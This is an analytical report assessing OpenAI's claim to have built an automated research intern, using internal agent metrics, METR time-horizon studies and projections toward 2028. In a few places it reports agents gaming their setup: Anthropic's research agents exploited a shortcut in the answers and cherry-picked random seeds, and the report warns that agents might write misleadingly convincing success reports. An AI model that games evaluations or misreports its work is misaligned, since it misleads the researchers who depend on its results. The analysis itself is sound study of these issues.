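These figures show that agents became a routine part of research at OpenAI in about eight months. They don't show what the agents cost the company because, as The Rundown AI pointed out, API prices do not measure what OpenAI pays to run its own models. The figure based on API prices would also rise if researchers delegated the same work to a more expensive model. Agent use also grew outside OpenAI. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) commented that agent-based programming had taken off at OpenAI in 2026 as it had for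 "pretty much everyone else". Many companies that spend heavily on coding agents would not claim to have a research intern.

OpenAI's most quoted number is that its research agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. OpenAI calculated agent-workdays by adding up the hours that all its research agents ran and dividing by eight. Until June 2026, the agents' total was smaller than total human working time.

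eWeek calculated that this amounts to 24.8 agent-hours (3.1 × 8) for each eight-hour day a person works. That is roughly one agent running round the clock for every researcher, or three agents running during office hours. Over a five-day working week, the total is 124 agent-hours, so a single agent could cover it and be idle for the other 44 hours of the week.

The ratio of agent time to human time measures hours spent rather than research done, so it includes the hours that agents waste. If a researcher sets three agents on the same bug and keeps the best fix, the time of all three counts. A better model that finished every job in half the time would halve the ratio, even though it did the same work. The ratio could also understate what agents contribute, since an agent sometimes gets more done in an hour than a person does.

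OpenAI wrote that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays "of effort" for every workday "of human labor". Putting people and agents in the same unit makes the ratio easy to read as a measure of output. Park went further, writing in a headline that agent labor was 3.1 times that of people. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, noted that the number sounds close to a claim that research at OpenAI had become three times faster, and argued that the data don't support this. The investor Tomasz Tunguz offered a better comparison, writing that a finance chief would call it paying for a second and third shift. Adding two shifts to a factory triples its output only if the new shifts are as productive as the first.

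OpenAI also counted the researchers who had four or more agents running at once at some point in the day, and found that the number was increasing. The count includes subagents, which an agent starts by itself to handle parts of a job, so a single instruction can bring a researcher to four. The Rundown AI reports that by October more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four. For comparison, Johnston and colleagues found that a little over 10 percent of Codex users managed three or more agents at once at some point in a week.

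The number of agents a person runs at once is better evidence of autonomy than running time is. Someone running four agents can't watch all of them closely, so each must be able to work for a while without help. But the count would be the same whether they could work alone for ten minutes or ten hours.

### Code, experiments and requests for help

OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster. It conceded that the amount of code, though easy to measure, is hard to interpret because its relationship to research progress is uncertain. For example, an agent may write a thousand lines where a careful engineer would have written fifty, and the agent would score higher on this measure.

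The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research. OpenAI reported that experiments per person, counting only people who ran at least one, rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Use of Codex rose over the same period, but so did OpenAI's computing power, as the company noted. A team that gets twice as many GPUs can run twice as many experiments without any help from agents. Experiments per GPU would be a fairer measure, although agents could inflate it by making it very easy to launch small, unnecessary experiments.

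The most interesting of these measures is probably the number of new posts per day in an internal OpenAI channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support. That number fell during 2026. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments also noticed falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, the questions had not moved to another channel run by people.

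If researchers stopped going to their colleagues with questions, the most likely reason is that agents were giving answers good enough to rely on. They would not have stopped just to make a chart look good. Better documentation or more stable infrastructure could also explain the change, and OpenAI has no comparison group that would rule these out. But this is good evidence that agents removed a real source of delay, which is part of what Pachocki promised in October 2025 when he talked about accelerating the company's researchers. It is weaker evidence of an intern, because explaining why a job crashed, though useful, usually takes much less than a few days.

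### How often agents succeeded

To measure task success, OpenAI randomly sampled 2 percent of conversations between January and July 2026. It then used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI system that can take several steps to examine a session before labeling it, to decide whether the agent had done what the researcher wanted. It sorted the tasks by difficulty, measured as the estimated time each would take a person. The hours in these results therefore refer to estimated human work, not agent running time.

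OpenAI found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But they still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. Over the last six months of the period, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

That last finding means that agents working alone completed fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person between half a day and a full day. More than half of the agents' successes involved an intervention, so even if they had succeeded at all of 100 such tasks, they would have done fewer than 50 unaided.

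The unaided rates in the November follow-up are well below that ceiling. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 13 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention in March and 35 percent in October. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the rate doubled from 23 to 46 percent. The September announcement fell between those dates, so the unaided rate for the longer tasks was probably between 13 and 35 percent when OpenAI said it had reached its goal.

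Gear Live argued that so much steering limits what the milestone proves, because agents that need "a hand on the wheel" this often are still tools, even if excellent ones. That is right but incomplete, because a count of interventions treats them all alike. Answering a question about which dataset to use, which is normal with any intern, counts the same as throwing out the agent's plan and writing a new one, which means the researcher did much of the work.

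The success rates have other weaknesses, and they don't all point the same way.

The classifier can be wrong. The main text of the post gives no error rate for it, and OpenAI acknowledged in the appendix that measures of this kind are complex to develop and validate. If the classifier sometimes counts a failed task as a success because the agent reported that everything works, the success rates are too high. A constant error would leave the trend intact, but the error could grow if newer agents write more convincing reports.

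The human times are estimates too. Researchers gave these tasks to agents to avoid doing them themselves, so in most cases nobody knows how long a person would have taken. If the estimates are twice as long as they should be, the four-to-eight-hour group consists of two-to-four-hour tasks. If they are too short, the agents are more capable than they appear.

OpenAI also left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 could not be classified, the reported success rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. The exclusion probably matters most for the tasks most like research, because a person may need days to decide whether an agent's analysis of an experiment was right, whereas it is obvious whether a crashed job runs again.

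Finally, researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and their choices changed. The Rundown AI points out that better models and better delegation could both explain the rise. This is a serious problem because success rates vary so much by task. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated in November that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for users. A team that split its requests evenly between the two would see a success rate of 52 percent. If it learned to send three monitoring jobs for every coding job, the rate would rise to about 66 percent with no improvement in the agents.

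Still, delegation probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Unaided success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, during which OpenAI released considerably stronger models. OpenAI also says researchers were handing over increasingly complex work, which should have lowered success rates.

### The missing group

None of this evidence covers tasks that take a few days. If a few days means two to four working days, such tasks take a skilled researcher 16 to 32 hours, but the longest group of tasks for which OpenAI stated a finding only goes up to eight hours. The November follow-up gave figures for the same group, and press coverage of it reported none for longer tasks.

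One innocent explanation is that OpenAI had too few cases. Its chart of success over time leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 different users. This rule is sensible, because a rate based on a dozen sessions would vary widely from month to month. But the data are a 2 percent sample, so 50 sessions correspond to about 2,500 in the full record. Researchers could have given agents 2,000 multi-day tasks in a month, and the chart would probably still have left them out.

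OpenAI can identify longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues counted Codex requests that would take an experienced person more than eight hours, and found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. The count includes requests whether or not Codex completed them, so it shows only that people were trying to delegate such work. For the intern goal, OpenAI could have searched its records for long tasks instead of sampling.

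### The objection that OpenAI graded itself

OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, collected the data, ran the classifier and announced the result. Gear Live raised this objection the day after the announcement, and it is fair. Even if everyone involved is honest, a company that wants to have met its deadline can decide many small questions in its own favor, such as how to estimate human time, which sessions to exclude and how much help is too much.

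OpenAI wrote that it had reached the goal according to its measurements, but it didn't say which ones it meant or what result would have counted as failure. This makes the problem worse, because two people looking at the same charts could disagree about whether OpenAI had met the goal, and neither could show the other to be wrong.

The best reply is that OpenAI also published unflattering evidence. It reported the interventions along with the rising success rates. It disclosed that its supply of computing power had grown along with the number of experiments, which makes the growth in experiments less impressive, and it warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with the measures in the post. In November it added the 25 percent success rate on serving code and, as The Rundown AI reports, complaints from its own staff about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. Fortune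 (2026) called the September post "unusually granular", and Park observed that AI laboratories often say their research is speeding up but rarely publish what each researcher spends or how often agents succeed.

This candor is a good reason to trust the numbers OpenAI published, but a much weaker reason to trust the claim about tasks of a few days, because OpenAI published no number for it.

Another reply is that heavy use of coding agents takes up GPUs that could otherwise run experiments, and computing power is one of the scarcest things an AI laboratory has. A company that only wanted to look automated would not need to let its median researcher use $600 of tokens a day, or $2,400 two months later. Heavy use also reflects thousands of separate decisions by people with work to finish, which are harder to stage than a demonstration.

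This argument has some merit, although researchers don't pay for their tokens and so have little reason to be economical. In the autumn, OpenAI tried to measure the value of agents more directly by asking 101 people how much of their team they would give up to have frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of headcount. That is striking, but the question was hypothetical, and respondents didn't have to say which colleagues they would give up.

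Heavy spending on agents shows that they are useful, but not that they do long tasks. A researcher could spend $600 a day on thirty $20 jobs that would each have taken a person an hour or less, and be delighted with the results.

An outside check would answer the objection better than either reply, and such checks are possible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that METR and three other organizations would begin assessments from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The same assessors could presumably examine a sample of multi-day research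 tasks if OpenAI asked them to.

### Which parts of the definition the data support

The published data strongly support the claim that OpenAI's agents carry out well-defined research tasks. By August, agents were doing a large amount of delegated work every day across the research organization and succeeding at a growing share of it. Some of that work was engineering support rather than research in a narrow sense, but human interns in AI laboratories also spend much of their time on such support.

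The data also show that people directed the work. They set the tasks, and on the longer ones they usually stepped in at least once before the agent succeeded.

The claim that some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days rests on OpenAI's word. Its data do allow a rough guess, though. In March, doubling the length of the task multiplied the unaided success rate by about 0.57 (from 23 to 13 percent). In October it multiplied the rate by about 0.76 (from 46 to 35 percent). If each further doubling had the same effect, the rates would continue like this:

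| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | OpenAI's estimate |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | OpenAI's estimate |
| 8 to 16 hours | 7% | 27% | Extrapolation |
| 16 to 32 hours (two to four days) | 4% | 20% | Extrapolation |

A trend line drawn through only two points is very unreliable, and the real rates could fall faster than it suggests, because a task of several days gives an agent more chances to make an early mistake and not notice it. But these rates are for agents working alone, and the definition allows for human direction. More than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention, so total successes were more than twice the unaided number. If that also held for tasks of two to four days, agents with some human help would have completed at least 8 percent of them at the March rate and at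 least 40 percent at the October rate.

September lies between the two. Either figure satisfies a definition that requires only that the system's tasks include some of this length and sets no success rate. OpenAI's claim is therefore quite believable even without the missing group, and it would have been believable, though only barely, at the bottom of the range. But a supervisor who gave an intern a three-day task would care a great deal whether the intern had an 8 percent or a 40 percent chance of finishing it.

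## Outside measurements of the length of task AI can complete

OpenAI published no success rate for tasks that would take a person a few days, so outside tests are the best check on that part of its claim. The longest series of these tests is in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the nonprofit METR updates as it tests new models. The results suggest that by early September 2026 the best public models could complete about half of the tidy, checkable software tasks that take a skilled person two working days. They also show roughly how ambitious the intern deadline was when Altman and Pachocki announced it.

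### How METR estimates a time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, because one very slow person distorts it less than they would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate.

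METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the method, found that horizons at 80 percent success were about one-fifth as long as those at 50 percent, which makes k about 0.86. With that k, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 80 percent of tasks that take a person about three hours, half of 16-hour tasks and 36 percent of 32-hour tasks.

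A 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success varies from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks it handles reliably can get much better results than the 50 percent suggests.

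The people METR times also need longer than someone who works on the project every day, because they have never seen it before, like a new hire or a freelancer. OpenAI defined its intern by the time a task takes "a skilled researcher". An OpenAI researcher who already knew the code would probably finish a 16-hour METR task in less than two days, so a model would need a METR horizon of more than 16 hours to match two days of that researcher's work.

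### How bold the date was in October 2025

In March 2025 the best public model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a revised version of the Kwa paper, puts the long-run doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. By July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had added that the doubling time had possibly shortened to four months in 2024. Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), placed the speedup later, estimating a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days, or four and a half months, in 2025. Anyone who set a date that October could therefore have known about both the seven-month trend and the estimates of faster recent growth.

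OpenAI did not give a task length for the intern until March 2026, so any test of how bold the October date was has to use that later standard of a few days, or 16 to 32 working hours. The next table shows the horizon each trend would have predicted for early September 2026.

| Starting point | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, March 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 6 hours | 23 hours |
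| 2.3 hours, August 2025 (GPT-5) | 8 hours | 22 hours |
| 5 hours, October 2025 (Pachocki's figure on the livestream) | 14 hours | 30 hours |

The slow trend falls short of two working days from every starting point, while the fast trend always lands inside the range. The intern date was therefore close to what the faster published trend implied, but meeting it required the recent pace to continue for another year, which many people doubted. The date would have seemed safer to Pachocki than to an outsider because his starting figure was about twice METR's.

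The deadline looks less ambitious if the intern only had to complete some tasks of this length, as the September definition says. Even a model on the slow trend, with a horizon of 6 hours, would complete about 30 percent of 16-hour tasks and 19 percent of 32-hour tasks if its success rate fell with task length in the usual way. Slow growth might have been enough to meet the definition, though probably not to produce a system that anyone would call an intern.

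In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress and has since joined METR, predicted a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. If growth was steady, her median implied a horizon of roughly 15 hours in early September, so she would have given slightly less than even odds of a two-day horizon by OpenAI's deadline. By 5 March, the new Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too conservative.

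Pachocki gave the standard of a few days that same month. Starting from 12 hours in February, even the slow trend reaches 24 hours by September. OpenAI was therefore no longer relying on the fast trend, although the uncertainty was very large. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

In 2025, the trends also rested on less data than the smooth chart suggested. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 tasks in the range that mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60 percent of tasks of one to two hours but on none of two to four hours, and the curve converted these results into a horizon of 59 minutes. Replacing a few tasks could have changed that estimate a lot.

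In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through that easy range between GPT-4 and early 2025. This probably explains some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, so the fast trend was weaker evidence in October 2025 than it seemed. But the models then kept up roughly that pace on much longer tasks, where Fithian found no such easy range.

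### The November 2026 measurements

In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on its task set were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, replaced the set with new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The public models tested reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

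OpenAI had announced its intern two and a half months earlier. At that rate of growth, the best horizon in early September was 27 / 2^(2.5/3.6), or about 17 hours (two working days). The same curve as before gives a success rate of about 51 percent on 16-hour tasks and 37 percent on 32-hour tasks. OpenAI's claim that its agents could do some tasks that take a few days is therefore consistent with the measurements by METR, which had no stake in whether OpenAI met its deadline.

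The 17-hour estimate is rough, partly because METR changed its tasks. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged an earlier set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent although the model was the same. The enlarged set had 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The November study's doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is therefore a little slower than METR's January estimate of 89 days. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 implies a doubling time of 4.2 months, if the two task sets are comparable at all.

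The human times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis, found that a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the September horizon anywhere from about 7 to 39 hours, or one to five working days. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

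Public models also lag behind the models laboratories use internally. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, about seven weeks before Anthropic announced the model, and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. If OpenAI's researchers had a similar lead over the public in early September, the horizon of their best agents was nearer 23 hours than 17. But 27 hours was the best result from any company, and OpenAI's models may have been somewhat behind it.

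The most serious weakness is that real research is messier than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of by an automatic test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, one reconstruction put the best horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents on real work.

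This comparison is not entirely fair to METR, because Naam's 26.7 hours came from converting scores on another index. METR's November results imply an 80 percent horizon of 3.4 hours for September (17 hours divided by five), which is about an eighth of Naam's figure but still 17 times as long as 12 minutes. Some of the difference probably comes from badly specified or impossible requests, which are rare in a benchmark. The rest suggests that a two-day horizon on METR's tasks is a poor guide to how often an agent would finish two days of ordinary work at OpenAI.

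### Tests closer to a researcher's work

Anthropic ran an experiment that comes very close to the definition of a research intern. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model well with supervision only from a weaker one. OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on the same problem, and its former co-leader Jan Leike is one of the paper's five authors.

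They measured success by the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong model would get 80 percent if trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70 percent using only the weak model's labels has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. Together, the agents ran for 800 hours, or 100 agent-workdays, at a cost of about $18,000.

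The agents proposed ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, with no fixed procedure. They improved much faster when people gave each one a different research direction, as a supervisor might for an intern. Agents left to choose for themselves soon settled on a few similar approaches.

A model with a horizon of about 12 hours beat two people who had worked for a week, probably because it could check its score as often as it liked. Nine agents worked in parallel, and they could submit answers to a grading system without limit, using each score to decide what to try next. They also exploited the setup. On a set of math problems, one agent noticed that the most frequent answer was often the correct one, which has nothing to do with learning from a weak supervisor.

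The agents' methods transferred only partly. Wen and colleagues tested two of them, developed on chat data, on math and coding problems. One worked on both, but the other failed on code. When they tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they set it up badly. Still, the experiment shows that by the first half of 2026 a rival's agents could do a well-defined research task that had taken people days, provided the task came with a reliable score.

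METR's time horizons describe models that work alone, whereas the intern works with people. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) tested people working with AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model), and METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI. But a gain that large between two models is consistent with the growth in METR's horizons, and it is measured in people's working time, which is closer to Pachocki's original promise to accelerate OpenAI's researchers.

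Tests of ordinary professional work have been less favorable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index. They were also newer than any model the public could use when OpenAI announced its intern.

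OpenAI's own test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, consists of problems that each delayed the company's research or engineering by at least a day, typically a training run that behaves strangely for no obvious reason. The model gets the relevant code and records and has one attempt to find the cause. Unlike most benchmark problems, these weren't written to be solvable, so they are hard in the way real research is. The models of 2025 solved very few of them.

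In one snapshot of *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*, a question on the prediction site Manifold, the traders' median was about 40 percent, though there were only about 15 of them and they bet play money. The question has the resolution criteria that the intern goal lacked. It names a judge, caps a model's computing power at what a person's wages for the same work would buy, and specifies what happens if OpenAI publishes no result. OpenAI could have defined its intern partly by a minimum score on this test, since a system that diagnosed half of the test's problems would clearly be saving its researchers days of work.

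### From 27 hours to March 2028

The November results also allow a projection to OpenAI's March 2028 target, 16 months after the study. The 80 percent column assumes that 80 percent horizons will still be about a fifth as long as 50 percent horizons.

| Doubling time | Basis | 50 percent horizon, March 2028 | 80 percent horizon, March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | November 2026 study | 590 hours (15 working weeks) | 120 hours (3 weeks) |
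| 4.2 months | Growth from 1 hour to 27 since March 2025 | 380 hours (9 to 10 weeks) | 75 hours (2 weeks) |
| 7 months | Long-run trend from 2019 to 2025 | 130 hours (3 weeks) | 26 hours (3 days) |

A system with a horizon of 15 weeks could complete half of the well-specified projects that take a person a whole summer, which is a reasonable reading of "larger research projects". One with a horizon of three weeks would be an excellent intern. The choice of trend matters about as much as it did for the first date, since the fastest and slowest rates in the table give horizons that differ by a factor of about four and a half, compared with about four then. An error of only 10 percent in either direction in the 3.6-month doubling time could put the horizon anywhere from about 440 to 830 hours.

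The faster rates deserve more weight because they describe recent progress and do not depend on METR's tasks alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But part of the recent growth probably came from companies devoting a rapidly rising share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, in which models practice on tasks and get rewards for success. Once that share is large, it can't keep rising for long, and growth could then slow.

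Testing whether a model can complete 590-hour tasks is also harder than extending the trend line to that length. To time three people on each of 20 such tasks, METR would have to pay for 35,400 hours of skilled work, or about 17 years of one person's time, so it will almost certainly have to rely on estimates. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, and METR's November study found models much less capable where it cannot. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarized a report in MIT Technology Review.

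OpenAI already has a definition of automated research that doesn't depend on task length. Its Preparedness Framework sets danger thresholds for its models, and the April 2025 version, published half a year before the livestream, included two for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher an assistant who is a very capable mid-career research engineer, which is more senior than an intern. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. A model can reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustaining that pace for several months.

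The fivefold speed-up is one of OpenAI's most checkable written claims about automated research, although what counts as a generation is debatable. The nearest outside measurement comes from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's finding that capabilities there were advancing roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. The baselines differ slightly, but even the top of that range is well below five.

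## What the 2028 researcher must do that the intern does not

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI system can finish, but not which parts of research it can do. A system that reliably completed 15-week projects might still need someone to choose them and to notice when a result was not worth having. So the difference between the intern and the researcher also depends on how much of the research process agents have taken over.

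### The six phases of AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a way to measure this. Economists often track automation with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks, but its tasks for computer researchers are too broad to be much help. Epoch AI wrote a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks that people do at a leading AI company, and grouped them into six phases.

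| Phase | Example |
|---|---|
| Decide | Choose whether next month's GPUs go to a new training method or an old one |
| Design | Turn a rough idea for the new method into an experiment with a fair comparison |
| Build | Write the code and assemble the data |
| Run | Notice that a training run has become unstable and restore it |
| Analyze | Work out whether a higher score means better reasoning or a leaked answer key |
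| Communicate | Write a memo that recommends dropping the method |

Epoch AI also rated, from 0 to 5, how far current AI automates each task. At 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At 4, it does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and corrects it. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. OpenAI's definition of the intern corresponds roughly to a 3 on building and running. A researcher that works "under human supervision" would need about a 4 in all six phases, and the October 2025 wording, "autonomously delivering", is closer to a 5. Epoch AI concedes that such ratings are subjective.

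In September, OpenAI classified the tokens its research agents had produced since January into the six phases. In January the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code, which is part of the Build phase. Agent use then grew in every category, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning was still "a minimal fraction" of the agents' output in August.

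This makes the gap look wider than it is. The decision to drop a project can fit in a sentence, while the project's code might take a million tokens. When Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers in 2024, it found that they too formed hypotheses quickly and spent most of their time on implementation, although both were crucial. Even if agents did all of the planning, planning would probably still be a small share of their tokens.

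A plainer statement in the same post is better evidence. OpenAI wrote that people still choose what its research should focus on and which ideas and findings deserve more work, and that they have the final say on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. Nearly all of these decisions belong to the Decide phase, and OpenAI did not claim that agents had begun to take it over.

### Choosing problems and judging results

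Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the progress of AI with an employee's career. A new engineer gets a specified task, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, the engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. OpenAI's intern does the first kind of work and some of the second. A system that delivers larger projects by itself has to do all of the second and at least some of the third, because new questions about what to do next keep coming up during a long project.

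The evidence that agents can choose good problems is thin. In April, Pachocki said on the podcast *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* that OpenAI's internal models had come up with some minor but impactful ideas. He was waiting for an insight that would intrigue him if it came from someone on his team.

In the weak-to-strong experiment that Wen and colleagues ran at Anthropic, agents left to choose their own directions soon converged on a few, but those with assigned directions often succeeded where the researchers had expected them to fail. Human judgment about which ideas will work is fairly poor too, so an automated researcher doesn't need excellent taste to match it.

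Judging results may be the harder problem. Wen and colleagues' agents did some of this well, usually testing which components of a method mattered and removing those that didn't. But they also cherry-picked random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set a training run's starting point. Repeating a run with many seeds and keeping the best score mostly measures luck. A human intern might also cherry-pick seeds, but a good supervisor would catch it, and the 2028 system is supposed to need much less supervision.

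Wen and colleagues concluded from this experiment that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without gaming them. For now, that is an obstacle to a fully automated researcher, because METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed in its November study useful, though METR also found in that study that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

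Pachocki made a similar distinction in March 2026. He trusted AI to run his experiments but, as The Decoder reported, did not think it was good enough to "take the reins and design the whole thing". Designing a complex system requires predicting how parts that don't exist yet will work together, and a mistake may not show for months. He made the remark nine months ago, though, about weaker models. In September he wrote that models could "carry out research projects", but did not say how much of the design people had done.

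### Staying on course for weeks

Agents have already worked on single projects for weeks. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a larger project, in which dozens of agents directed by the company's staff spent 24 days translating the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages, into a form a computer can check.

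In both cases the agents had a human proof to follow and software that could check each step, so they would have discovered a mistake almost at once. Research is closer to what Epoch AI describes, which is coordinating five projects at the same time, with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success. There is much less public evidence that agents can do that for a week, let alone three months.

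A longer project also gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a mistake it can't recover from in every hour of work. To have a 50 percent chance of finishing a three-month project of 500 working hours, it must keep that hourly risk to about 0.14 percent. At 1 percent an hour, it would finish fewer than one project in a hundred. The best public model in METR's November study had a 50 percent chance of finishing a 27-hour task, which implies a risk of about 2.5 percent an hour, so the rate would have to fall by a factor of about 18.

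Every human researcher makes at least one serious mistake in 500 hours of work, but people finish long projects because they notice that something is off and go back. OpenAI's agents are getting better at this, since they complete a growing share of tasks without intervention, but in the first half of 2026 people still stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents recover best when an error is visible, as when a training run crashes, but there is no such sign when an agent builds on a result that was wrong in the second week.

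### What the proofs of autumn 2026 show about research

The most impressive evidence of AI's abilities comes from mathematics. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, after working on it with Claude. These proofs are far harder than most of what an AI researcher does in a year. It would be odd if a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis couldn't plan a few months of machine-learning experiments.

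It might be less odd than it sounds, because both proofs exist in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. A model can try ten thousand approaches to a lemma and keep the one that Lean accepts, using only computing time on the failures. Nobody has a program that can check a decision to commit a quarter of the year's GPUs to a new architecture. The results come months later and are often ambiguous.

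The checker also helps in training, because it can supply the reward that reinforcement learning needs. Pachocki wrote in September that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. If so, the gap between models' skill at proofs and their research judgment could widen even while both improve.

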